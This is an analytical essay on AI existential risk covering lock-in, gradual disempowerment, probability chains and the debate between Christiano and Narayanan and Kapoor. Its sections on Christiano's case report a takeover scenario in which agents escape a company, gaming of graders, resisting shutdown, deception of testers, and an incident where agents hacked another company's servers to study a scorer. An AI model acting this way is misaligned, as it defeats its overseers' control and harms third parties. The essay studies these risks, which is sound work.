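| Usual cause of change | How advanced AI could remove it | What could still bring change |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die | Digital minds don't age, and new medicine might stop people from ageing | Rivals can still remove a ruler who doesn't age |
| New generations have different values | Rulers could design AI successors, and perhaps children, to share theirs | The design may go wrong |
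| Soldiers, officials and workers can refuse to cooperate | Loyal machines could do their jobs | Physical work may take a long time to automate |
| New technology upsets the balance of power | Invention would slow as people ran out of things to discover | That point may be very far off |
| Foreign rivals compete or invade | One power could dominate, or defence could become much easier than attack | Attackers may find an answer, as they did to castles and trenches |

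Copying a ruler's mind would remove several of these causes. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies, though the copies might not trust one another. Lock-in could also happen without a tyrant. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older generations die and others with better ideas replace them. If morality advances in the same way, people who design their successors to share their values could halt moral progress without meaning to.

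A regime wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. It could use ten secure years to develop the means of holding on for twenty more, and those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 20% chance of losing power in its first ten years and that each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 20% per period, the government has about an 11% chance of surviving ten periods and will almost certainly fall in the end. If it halves the risk each time, its chance of never falling is

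$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \dots \approx 0.65$$

So the disagreement is about whether a regime could keep reducing its risk that quickly. No regime has ever done this, though all of them lacked the technologies in the table.

MacAskill uses the United States as an example of long persistence. Its founders wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in a modified but recognisable form for about 250 years. They did this without advanced technology, which counts against the idea that the effects of every event fade with time. However, the same constitution protected slavery until 1865, when that protection ended after a civil war. The parts that lasted did so because later generations, who were free to amend them, mostly chose to keep them. If an AGI had enforced the original text as the founders understood it, slavery might have lasted too.

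The Khmer Rouge, who took power in Cambodia in 1975 and held it for less than four years, show how quickly a regime can fall. They abolished religion and purged their own party, and MacAskill cites them as evidence that rulers commonly try to entrench themselves. But the purges drove some officers to flee to Vietnam, which invaded with their help in December 1978 and took the capital within two weeks.

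Loyal machines would have prevented the defections from the Khmer Rouge, but Vietnam could still have invaded. A regime that replaces disloyal people with machines can therefore still fall to a stronger neighbour, so lock-in is much more plausible for a power that dominates the world than for an ordinary country. Cambodia also shows that overthrowing a regime does not undo the harm it did, since the Khmer Rouge's rule killed well over a million people.

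### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a dictator or a rebellious AI. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought. Companies need staff, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.

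As AI gets better and cheaper, it replaces people in these roles, often because each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it. Institutions then have less reason to respond to what people want. Losses in one area also worsen losses in others, since people who no longer earn wages have less political influence, and governments that care less about them have less reason to protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become effectively irreversible. People might stay prosperous but lose their say, or they might eventually struggle to meet their basic needs.

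*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the text that AI systems process, compares a future in which governments no longer need their citizens with states that live on oil money and so depend less on their citizens' work. Its examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and it claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. The political comparison is better, because the rulers of those two countries never face an election that could remove them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, if they already exist, which supports the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments stop needing their citizens.

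The process could begin well before AI fully replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work no longer reflects their human members' values, economically and culturally important work will drift away from what people care about.

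Jedlička objects that accounts like these describe a society sliding towards disaster with almost no opposition. New technology has often provoked resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. The same decline also may not happen everywhere, because the European Union has strong protections for workers and China's Communist Party can control how companies use AI.

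This is a good objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but resistance depends on having something to withhold. The screenwriters had power because the studios couldn't yet make films without them. Once an employer or a government doesn't need people's work, a strike does it little harm, and people have to rely on votes and laws, which the process weakens. Differences between countries help only if those that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't. Resistance therefore looks most useful early on, when many people may still find the changes convenient.

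### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. A *decisive* risk is the risk of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An *accumulative* risk is the risk that many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, insecure household devices give attackers a way into networks, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then a cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people don't cooperate with the response because they believe nothing they hear, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.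 Institutions stop working in this scenario, whereas Kulveit and colleagues imagine institutions that run well without people.

None of the earlier problems could end civilisation by itself, but each makes the blackout harder to survive. If Kasirzadeh is right, people working to limit propaganda or surveillance today are also working to reduce existential risk.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and people have always rebuilt. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier civilisation, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted all of it. This explains how a collapse could become global, but doesn't show that it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, and the global connections that spread the virus also helped recovery by spreading vaccines. For the collapse to last, something else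 would have to follow, such as a nuclear war that left too few survivors to rebuild, or a regime that seized power in the chaos and kept it.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI can raise existential risk without directly causing a catastrophe and without being superhuman. A *risk factor* is anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's existence by itself but could lead governments to use nuclear or biological weapons.

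Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several such routes from AI that already existed or was close to use:

- Rivalry over AI could increase tension between nuclear powers, and with it the chance that one of them strikes first.
- Recommendation algorithms that spread false information could stop people from cooperating in a severe pandemic.
- Surveillance systems could help a repressive government to stay in power.
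- Companies or countries racing each other could skip safety work, and might still be doing so when someone builds AGI.

The routes are plausible, and the last two lead directly to lock-in and loss of control. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much risk any of them adds, and they deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits. AI might also speed up vaccine development or help governments verify treaties. Their argument therefore shows that present systems can affect the long run, but not whether they make catastrophe more likely on balance. The argument doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon, so someone who expects AGI in 2090 could accept it.

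### Which outcomes allow recovery?

| Outcome | What people could do in time | What they could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Stop the harm from spreading, or protect isolated groups | Nothing |
| AI systems take control | Shut them down or cut off their access | Very little, unless the systems fail |
| A regime locks itself in | Vote it out, revolt or get help from abroad | Little, unless its enforcement fails or its leaders relent |
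| Institutions stop needing people | Vote, strike and pass laws | Less and less, with no clear point of no return |
| Society collapses after many smaller shocks | Repair what the shocks have weakened | Rebuild, if enough people and knowledge survive |

The number of deaths is a poor guide to whether people could recover. A collapse could kill billions and still leave survivors whose descendants rebuild over a few centuries. Sienicki and Sienicki would count that as recovery even if the new civilisation had quite different institutions and technology, as long as it had a viable future. A comfortable dictatorship might kill almost nobody and last much longer than the rebuilding would take.

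### Acting before anyone knows

Most of the useful actions in the table have to be taken early, before people can be sure they are necessary. This is an example of the *Collingridge dilemma*, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't predict its effects. By the time they can see those effects, businesses, laws and habits have adapted to the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

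The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* applies the dilemma to AI. Researchers who study systems already in use tend to react to mistakes, such as racial bias in software that rates prisoners for parole. Those who study human-level AI have so little information that they struggle to say what to do now. The essay proposes looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when effects may be close enough to predict but not yet entrenched.

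That range is sensible for a technology that develops steadily, but it is much harder to use when informed forecasters disagree by two decades about when AI will replace skilled workers. If the earliest forecasts are right, some of the most important decisions will come in less than five years.

Another response is to prefer decisions that people can reverse, which doesn't require knowing what will go wrong. Collingridge recommended keeping technologies flexible for this reason. A company that offers a model only through its own servers, for example, can still withdraw it. But a decision can become harder to reverse as people come to rely on it. A tax office could easily drop an AI system after a six-month trial, but after ten years it might have to find and train thousands of people to do the work again.

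## If powerful AI arrives soon, does catastrophe follow?

Time horizons and benchmark scores measure what AI can do. They don't show whether anyone will put an AI system in charge of a power grid, whether it would misuse that position, or whether people could stop it in time. So someone who expects superhuman AI by 2028 can still think catastrophe is very unlikely.

### Five links in a chain

In most accounts, an AI catastrophe requires five things to happen. The table gives invented probabilities for each. Each figure is the chance of that event given that the events above it have happened, so multiplying down a column gives the chance of catastrophe.

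| Link | Optimist | Middle | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build a capable enough system within twenty years | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| It gets wide access to computers, money or equipment, by permission or by force | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Someone misuses it, or it pursues aims that nobody intended | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Defences such as monitoring and security fail | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Nobody contains the harm in time | 10% | 30% | 60% |
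| **Catastrophe** | 0.02% | 1.1% | 17% |
| **Catastrophe, if developers do build the system** | 0.05% | 1.9% | 19% |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by at most a factor of six on any single link, but their results differ by a factor of almost 900.

Sceptics often argue that AI becomes an existential risk only if a long series of conditions holds, any one of which could fail. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) record this argument in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections, and reply that AI is already harmful and that even a benign system would be a disaster in the wrong hands. Their reply gives reason to think that some routes to harm depend on few conditions, but it doesn't make the routes that depend on many any more likely.

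A better reply is that people often multiply the links as if they were independent. Suppose the last three each have a 30% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 2.7%. But they might all depend on whether the system is good at deceiving people. Say there is a 25% chance that it is, in which case each link has an 80% chance, and that otherwise each has a 13.3% chance. Each link still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now

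$$0.25 \times 0.8^3 + 0.75 \times 0.133^3 \approx 0.13$$

That is nearly five times as high. The dependence can also make later links less likely, because developers who catch a system misbehaving early may tighten their defences.

A single chain also covers only one route. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two main routes to extinction in the literature, one through accidents and misuse and the other through AI with aims that conflict with people's. Avoiding one does not rule out the other. There are also many developers, and a commenter on *Why I’m Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk*, a 2022 forum post, pointed out that one careless laboratory may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if all the others are careful. If ten developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least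 one did so would be $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%.

So it is easy to make catastrophe look unlikely by splitting one route into more steps, or likely by listing more routes.

Someone who finds all three columns equally believable still has to choose how to combine them. The simple average of the last row is about 7%, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the three figures and takes the cube root, is only 1.2%. The choice matters a great deal in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a competition entry by Bates that chains uncertain probabilities together and puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%. Bates argues that simple averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the forum discussion of the essay, one commenter thought the case for the geometric mean was much weaker than the essay implied.

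The simple average seems right for deciding what to do. If one of the three columns is true and nobody knows which, the chance of catastrophe is 7%. But Bates is right that the average leaves out useful information. About nine-tenths of that 7% comes from the pessimist's column, so finding out whether the pessimist is right would be very valuable.

### Why Christiano thinks the links would hold

In lectures and interviews in November 2026, Paul Christiano made a detailed case for the pessimistic view. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would "call the shots". Wells quotes him as saying that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards.

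In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises the scenario. It begins like the Hugging Face attack, with a group of agents inside an AI company, but these agents are far more capable. They gain effective control of the company and copy themselves out of it. Billions of copies then take over internet-dependent infrastructure and overthrow the American government.

In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and the chance of a takeover in that year at around 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the remaining links together have a probability of about 30%, higher than the figure in the pessimist's column above. Christiano's own figure for those links may be higher still, because his 10% includes scenarios where developers slow down and his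 one in three excludes them.

His main reason concerns training. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Suppose a program grades an AI's work. As long as the grader can tell good work from bad, an AI that aims to help behaves the same as one that aims for a high score. Wherever the grader makes mistakes, the AI that aims for the score does better, so training strengthens that aim. A more capable AI can find more of those mistakes. In the extreme case, the surest way to get a high score is to take control of the grader and keep people from taking it back.

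Swoboda and colleagues explain that staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, so a system might resist its developers' attempts to shut it down or correct it. This includes the goal of earning a high score, which a system can't do once it is switched off.

Developers can repair a faulty grader or penalise the cheating they catch, but such penalties also favour cheating that nobody detects. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, according to Patel, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

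Developers can use several approaches at once, so that last judgement is less bleak than it sounds. If four independent methods each had a 40% chance of working, there would be an 87% chance that at least one worked. But the methods could fail together if they share a weakness, such as depending on people being able to tell whether a system is deceiving them.

The best recent evidence for the mechanism is the Hugging Face attack, which the agents carried out mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. It is an unusually clear case of an AI system putting its score above its developer's wishes. Less dramatic cheating is common enough that METR has people check suspicious runs before it counts them as successes.

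This supports the third link in the chain much better than the fourth and fifth. An agent that cheats on a test may not pursue any goal after the test ends. A takeover would require that narrow habit to become an aim that the system pursued for weeks or months across many situations, while hiding it from people and other AI systems. Nobody has observed that, and AI is still much worse at open-ended work than at tasks a program can score. Christiano argues that the gap could close within months if AI takes over AI research, so his short-term warning depends heavily on the unsettled question of recursive self-improvement.

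### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can intervene at several points to prevent catastrophe. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously without escaping human control.

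Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because of better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, and they doubt that it will be much more capable than people using AI.

Most researchers who worry about superintelligence assume that it will become powerful, so they concentrate on *alignment*, the effort to make AI pursue the aims people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining much power. Engineers already know many ways to do this, such as giving a program only the access its task requires, installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit, and using simpler, more reliable AI to monitor the more capable kind. The market should help,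 because businesses don't want products they can't control.

They also think companies will give AI important responsibilities only after it has handled smaller ones well. If a robot sent to a shop to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

The Hugging Face attack poses a problem for this part of the case. Nobody had given those agents any responsibility, yet they broke into another company's servers. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risk comes mainly from deploying AI, but this system did damage before anyone released it. The attack also poses a problem for the idea that people can always rely on their own AI helpers, since some may have the same faults as the system they are monitoring.

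Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In one comparison, AI increased charitable donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did. This makes assurances about human judgement less comforting, but it does not settle whether the prediction is right. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this sort because people often give to charity willingly. A fairer test would ask people to do something they would normally refuse.

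#### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades, because inventions take a long time to put to use. Someone has to turn an invention into products, and organisations then have to change how they work. Development is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. The AI program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person within hours, by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades, because a crash does far more harm than a lost game.

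The argument from slow adoption is a good one about jobs, but attackers don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson had agreed with them about the labour market but not about safety, partly because AI can develop abilities that even its makers didn't expect. Slow adoption elsewhere also does little to restrain an AI company that uses its own agents for research.

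#### Resilience instead of prohibition

To prevent misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences outside the AI model. A persuasive email can serve advertising or fraud, and the model that writes it has no information about which. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message. AI also helps defenders. Programs that anyone can download have searched for software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. These programs have helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had better access to their own systems.

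Narayanan and Kapoor admit that such transitions can be rough. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and many hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended today. The internet survived that period because most of the damage could be repaired. With a dangerous biological virus, people would not have the same chance to improve their defences between attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic genetic material and controlling access to dangerous supplies, which would help whether or not attackers use AI.

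They prefer this kind of *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover, to *nonproliferation*, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck for AI, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best. Keeping AI from spreading would therefore require ever more intrusive controls, and everyone would be exposed when the controls failed. Nonproliferation would also concentrate power in a few companies and governments.

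Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a few months might be enough to fix the most dangerous flaws in important software before attackers find them. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also concede that the American government has done little to build resilience. A government that can't organise its own defences may do better by restricting a handful of companies, even if some developers get around the restrictions.

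The disagreement is hardest to resolve through compromise when a policy reduces one danger but increases the other. For example, releasing powerful models openly gives more defenders access to AI and spreads power more widely, but if one of those models could escape human control, nobody could recall it.

#### What changed in 2026

The position became more conditional during 2026. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced STABL, a research organisation whose work will include looking for early signs of recursive self-improvement. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but human and organisational change to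 limit its effects. In their first tests, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

That is useful evidence that AI cannot yet run research alone. It is less reassuring about next year, because agents have improved quickly at other tasks.

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not try to estimate probabilities, which the essay's critics and admirers often overlook. They could be right about that outcome even if takeover has a 10% chance, as Christiano estimates.

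### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept the 10% figure. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that governments should ignore such figures because nobody has a sound way to produce them.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past AI extinctions to count. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand the physics and have observed thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory covers the development and control of AI. That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ enormously. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another and still gave these estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100:

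| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

A good record on other questions doesn't show whose estimate to trust, because a forecaster could exaggerate the odds of rare disasters for a whole career without anyone being able to tell from the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. This difference affects so few forecasts, and changes the scores so little, that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

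Self-selection may skew forecasters' dates for powerful AI. It may also inflate their estimates of the risk, because people who fear extinction are more likely to join communities that forecast it.

This is a strong case against treating 10% as a measurement, and Christiano's rapid changes of estimate are a good example of the problem. But a reader commenting under the essay points out its main weakness, which is that the same uncertainty prevents anyone from justifying "negligible" either. Narayanan and Kapoor also assert that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, which is itself a probability judgement without a reference class.

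They reply on democratic grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can't reasonably reject, so the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The same reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also work if the risk is high. A government that ignores the high estimates has chosen to act as though they were wrong, with no better evidence than the people who made them had.

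Numbers are still useful for showing what people disagree about, because "unlikely" can mean 2% to one reader and 30% to another. Forecasts also let people say in advance what would change their minds. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the combined Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% in mid-February 2022, while published commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in the same way, but people can forecast its possible precursors, such as an AI system copying itself beyond its developer's reach.

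Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes a related distinction by calling catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show that. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further observations settled which. The comparison supports more research, but not relaxing in the meantime. Observing an asteroid doesn't make it more dangerous, but the most informative test of a superintelligent system would be to build one, and that could create the danger being studied.

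### Could AI be useful without dangerous agents?

The 2022 post on near-term optimism predicted that existential risk would not be high for the next 10 to 20 years. It expected companies to keep improving general models for a while, then turn them into smaller specialised tools that were easier to check. Those tools would satisfy most customers, so nobody would need sophisticated and potentially dangerous agents soon.

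Companies did build the general models, and they also sell many smaller ones. But they turned the general models into agents too, and these now do much of the coding at leading AI companies. One commenter on the post had pointed out that a model that only predicts text can act like an agent if a program carries out its outputs as actions and feeds the results back to it. Another correctly doubted that useful tools would stop laboratories from pursuing AGI.

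It may still be possible to get most of AI's benefits without agents. Bengio and others proposed in 2025 that developers build a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals in the world. But the expectation that companies would choose that path by themselves has proved wrong. An agent that finishes a job is worth more to most customers than a tool that advises on it, so a safer design would have to be nearly as useful or be backed by law.

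The post's forecast about existential risk could still prove right, since its period runs to at least 2032. Widely used AI agents have caused nothing close to a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor expected that systems trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a single long-term objective would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended settings. That looks half right, since such training has made agents much better at coding but not yet reliable at work that requires judgement.

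### Would the first serious failure come too late?

If people will keep building AI agents, the remaining hope is that they will fix the agents' faults as they appear. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument and list it among the three most common popular arguments against existential risk from AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a careful version in 2019, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and he expected people to learn from the smaller failures instead of just working around them. He put the chance that things would go well by default at about 90%.

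Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy compare Shah's approach to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is on fire. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Shah expected warning signs before a catastrophe. His approach depends on people noticing those signs, understanding what caused them, and having time to act.

The Hugging Face attack was about as good a warning as anyone could hope for, because it did limited harm, left a detailed record and came from a system that its developer could still switch off. But cutting off the agents' access only worked around the problem, in Shah's terms. To fix the cause, developers would have to change whatever in training made the agents so focused on the scorer, and the outside investigators did not examine that training.

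People may have less time to fix failures than they did with earlier technologies. Suppose a proper fix takes two years to develop. If AI's time horizon doubles every seven months, it will be about 11 times as long when the fix is ready. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 100 times as long. A safeguard designed for the system that failed might not work on the system then in use.

A deceptive system would be even harder to learn from, because it might behave well until misbehaving was likely to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem. They note that developers can examine a system's internal workings, and that better AI improves detection of deception as well as deception itself. They may be right, but leading models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them, so a lack of visible failures is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

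People may still be unable to design every safeguard in advance. Christiano hopes that AI systems will help solve the problem during the rapid progress he fears, a plan described in Patel's interview as building the plane while flying it. If that is the best plan, people will have to fix at least some of the problems as they appear.

They can do so only if they are able to slow down when something goes wrong. Christiano worries that they couldn't, because China or someone else might steal a company's most advanced system and carry on with it. He therefore wants security to come before better algorithms. People can start protecting models and research secrets without knowing how superintelligence will work, and doing so takes time, so the preparation premise is strongest there. The same is true of protecting hospitals' computers and screening orders for genetic material, which Narayanan and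 Kapoor want governments to do whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

Starting early could still be a mistake if it drew attention away from harms that AI is causing now, a complaint Swoboda and colleagues call the "Distraction Argument". They break it into claims that talk of extinction has effects such as more hype and investment, and find the evidence for a causal link lacking. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. The Distraction Argument is about priorities, so even if talk of extinction did distract people from algorithmic bias, that would not make any step in the case for catastrophe less likely to be true.

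## Does the case rest on the far future or on people alive today?

About three-quarters of the people who will be alive in 2046 have already been born, so a catastrophe within twenty years would mostly harm people alive today. This is one reason proponents stress that the danger is near. If it is near enough, even people who don't care about the far future have reason to prevent it.

The far future still affects how much people should give up to prevent an AI catastrophe. A longtermist has reason to delay powerful AI for longer, and to spend more on helping a few survivors rebuild, than someone who counts only people alive today.

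### "You and everyone you know"

The best-known short version of the present-day case is Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. Writing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, Alexander complained that they often introduced the subject by asking whether people in the year 30,000 matter as much as people today. But Cotra's *Biological Anchors* forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a median date of around 2050. Alexander wrote that for anyone under about 50, AI might kill "you and everyone you know".

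Alexander did find a case where the two views give different answers. Suppose you can either rescue a billion people from poverty for certain, or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives. Someone who counts only present people should be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war, because the war would also stop all later generations from existing.

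Alexander thinks real choices almost never look like this. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which a very good charity could save for about $30 million. Any project that reduces the risk by more than one in a million for that money therefore does more good than the charity, even if future people count for nothing. He expects that $30 million could do much better than that. He may be right, but nobody can measure a change of one in a million, so the comparison rests on judgement.

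One reply was that "existential risk" is a poor name for what Alexander had in mind because the term, like "longtermism", refers to humanity's long-term potential and so to the far future. On that view, someone who wants to leave out the far future should talk about the risk that everyone dies soon. The difference matters for outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship, which might kill nobody.

MacAskill, a leading longtermist, raised a practical objection in the comments. If advocates persuade people that AI is enormously important but not that future generations matter, some may decide that a long and blissful life for themselves is worth a small chance of extinction, and try to speed AI up. He would rather promote longtermism, though not *strong longtermism*, which makes protecting future generations the top priority.

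Another commenter pointed out that the case based on people alive today needs a fairly high probability, perhaps 1% or more. For a longtermist, a 0.1% chance over thirty years would still make AI one of the most important problems in the world.

### What a government would pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, try to base the case on people alive today, with the method American agencies already use to judge road safety and pollution rules. They think democratic governments can't rely on the usual longtermist argument, for two reasons. Many voters reject its premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed, and it would justify extreme sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk.

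They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and mostly borrow their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord. Over the next hundred years these are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(0.90\times 0.97\times 0.95)\approx 17\%$$

If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade. The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills at least five billion would give each person at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Multiplying the two gives 1.03%, or about 1% after allowing for people who die of something else first. On these figures, an American is about ten times as likely to die in a global catastrophe in the next ten years as in a car accident.

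Shulman and Thornley list measures the American government could take to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, including prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They put the total cost at under $400 billion over ten years, and assume that together the measures would reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

Agencies value safety measures by the *value of a statistical life*, which they work out from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $7 million. The Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, and $7 million is the low end of its range.

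| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | at least 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved, on average, in a population of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

So the package passes the cost-benefit test. Roughly 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, which makes it worth about $517 billion to them alone. The calculation leaves out the benefits to people in other countries and in the far future, as well as the benefits of preventing smaller disasters. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

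The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. To defend it, they ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That helps to explain the claim but isn't evidence for it. Still, at their most cautious values, the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the 1.85% total. If the true risk were a tenth as high, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even, which is much harder to believe.

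### The part that comes from AI

Ord's 10% estimate for AI equals 1.05% per decade if spread evenly over the century. That is more than half of the total risk, but AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion, or about 3%, of the package's cost. That $10 billion would pay for itself if it alone removed about one part in 700 of the AI risk.

Spreading the risk evenly is an odd assumption for AI, because the argument is that the danger comes when AI becomes powerful. The table shows what happens if more of the risk comes soon. The third row combines Ord's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives with the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied.

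| How the AI risk is spread | Risk per decade, for now | Each American's risk of dying from it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% evenly over a century | 1.05% | 0.6% |
| 5% over the next two decades, the rest later | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 8% by 2050 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| All 10% in the next two decades | 5.1% | 2.9% |

Moving the same 10% risk of catastrophe into the next twenty years makes AI nearly five times as dangerous to someone alive today. The timing matters much less to a longtermist, although an earlier catastrophe leaves less time to prepare. A case based on people alive today therefore depends much more on the premise that powerful AI will arrive soon than a longtermist case does.

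Shulman and Thornley acknowledge in a note that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, which would make the risk this decade lower than their average. They think better preparation in later decades would partly offset this.

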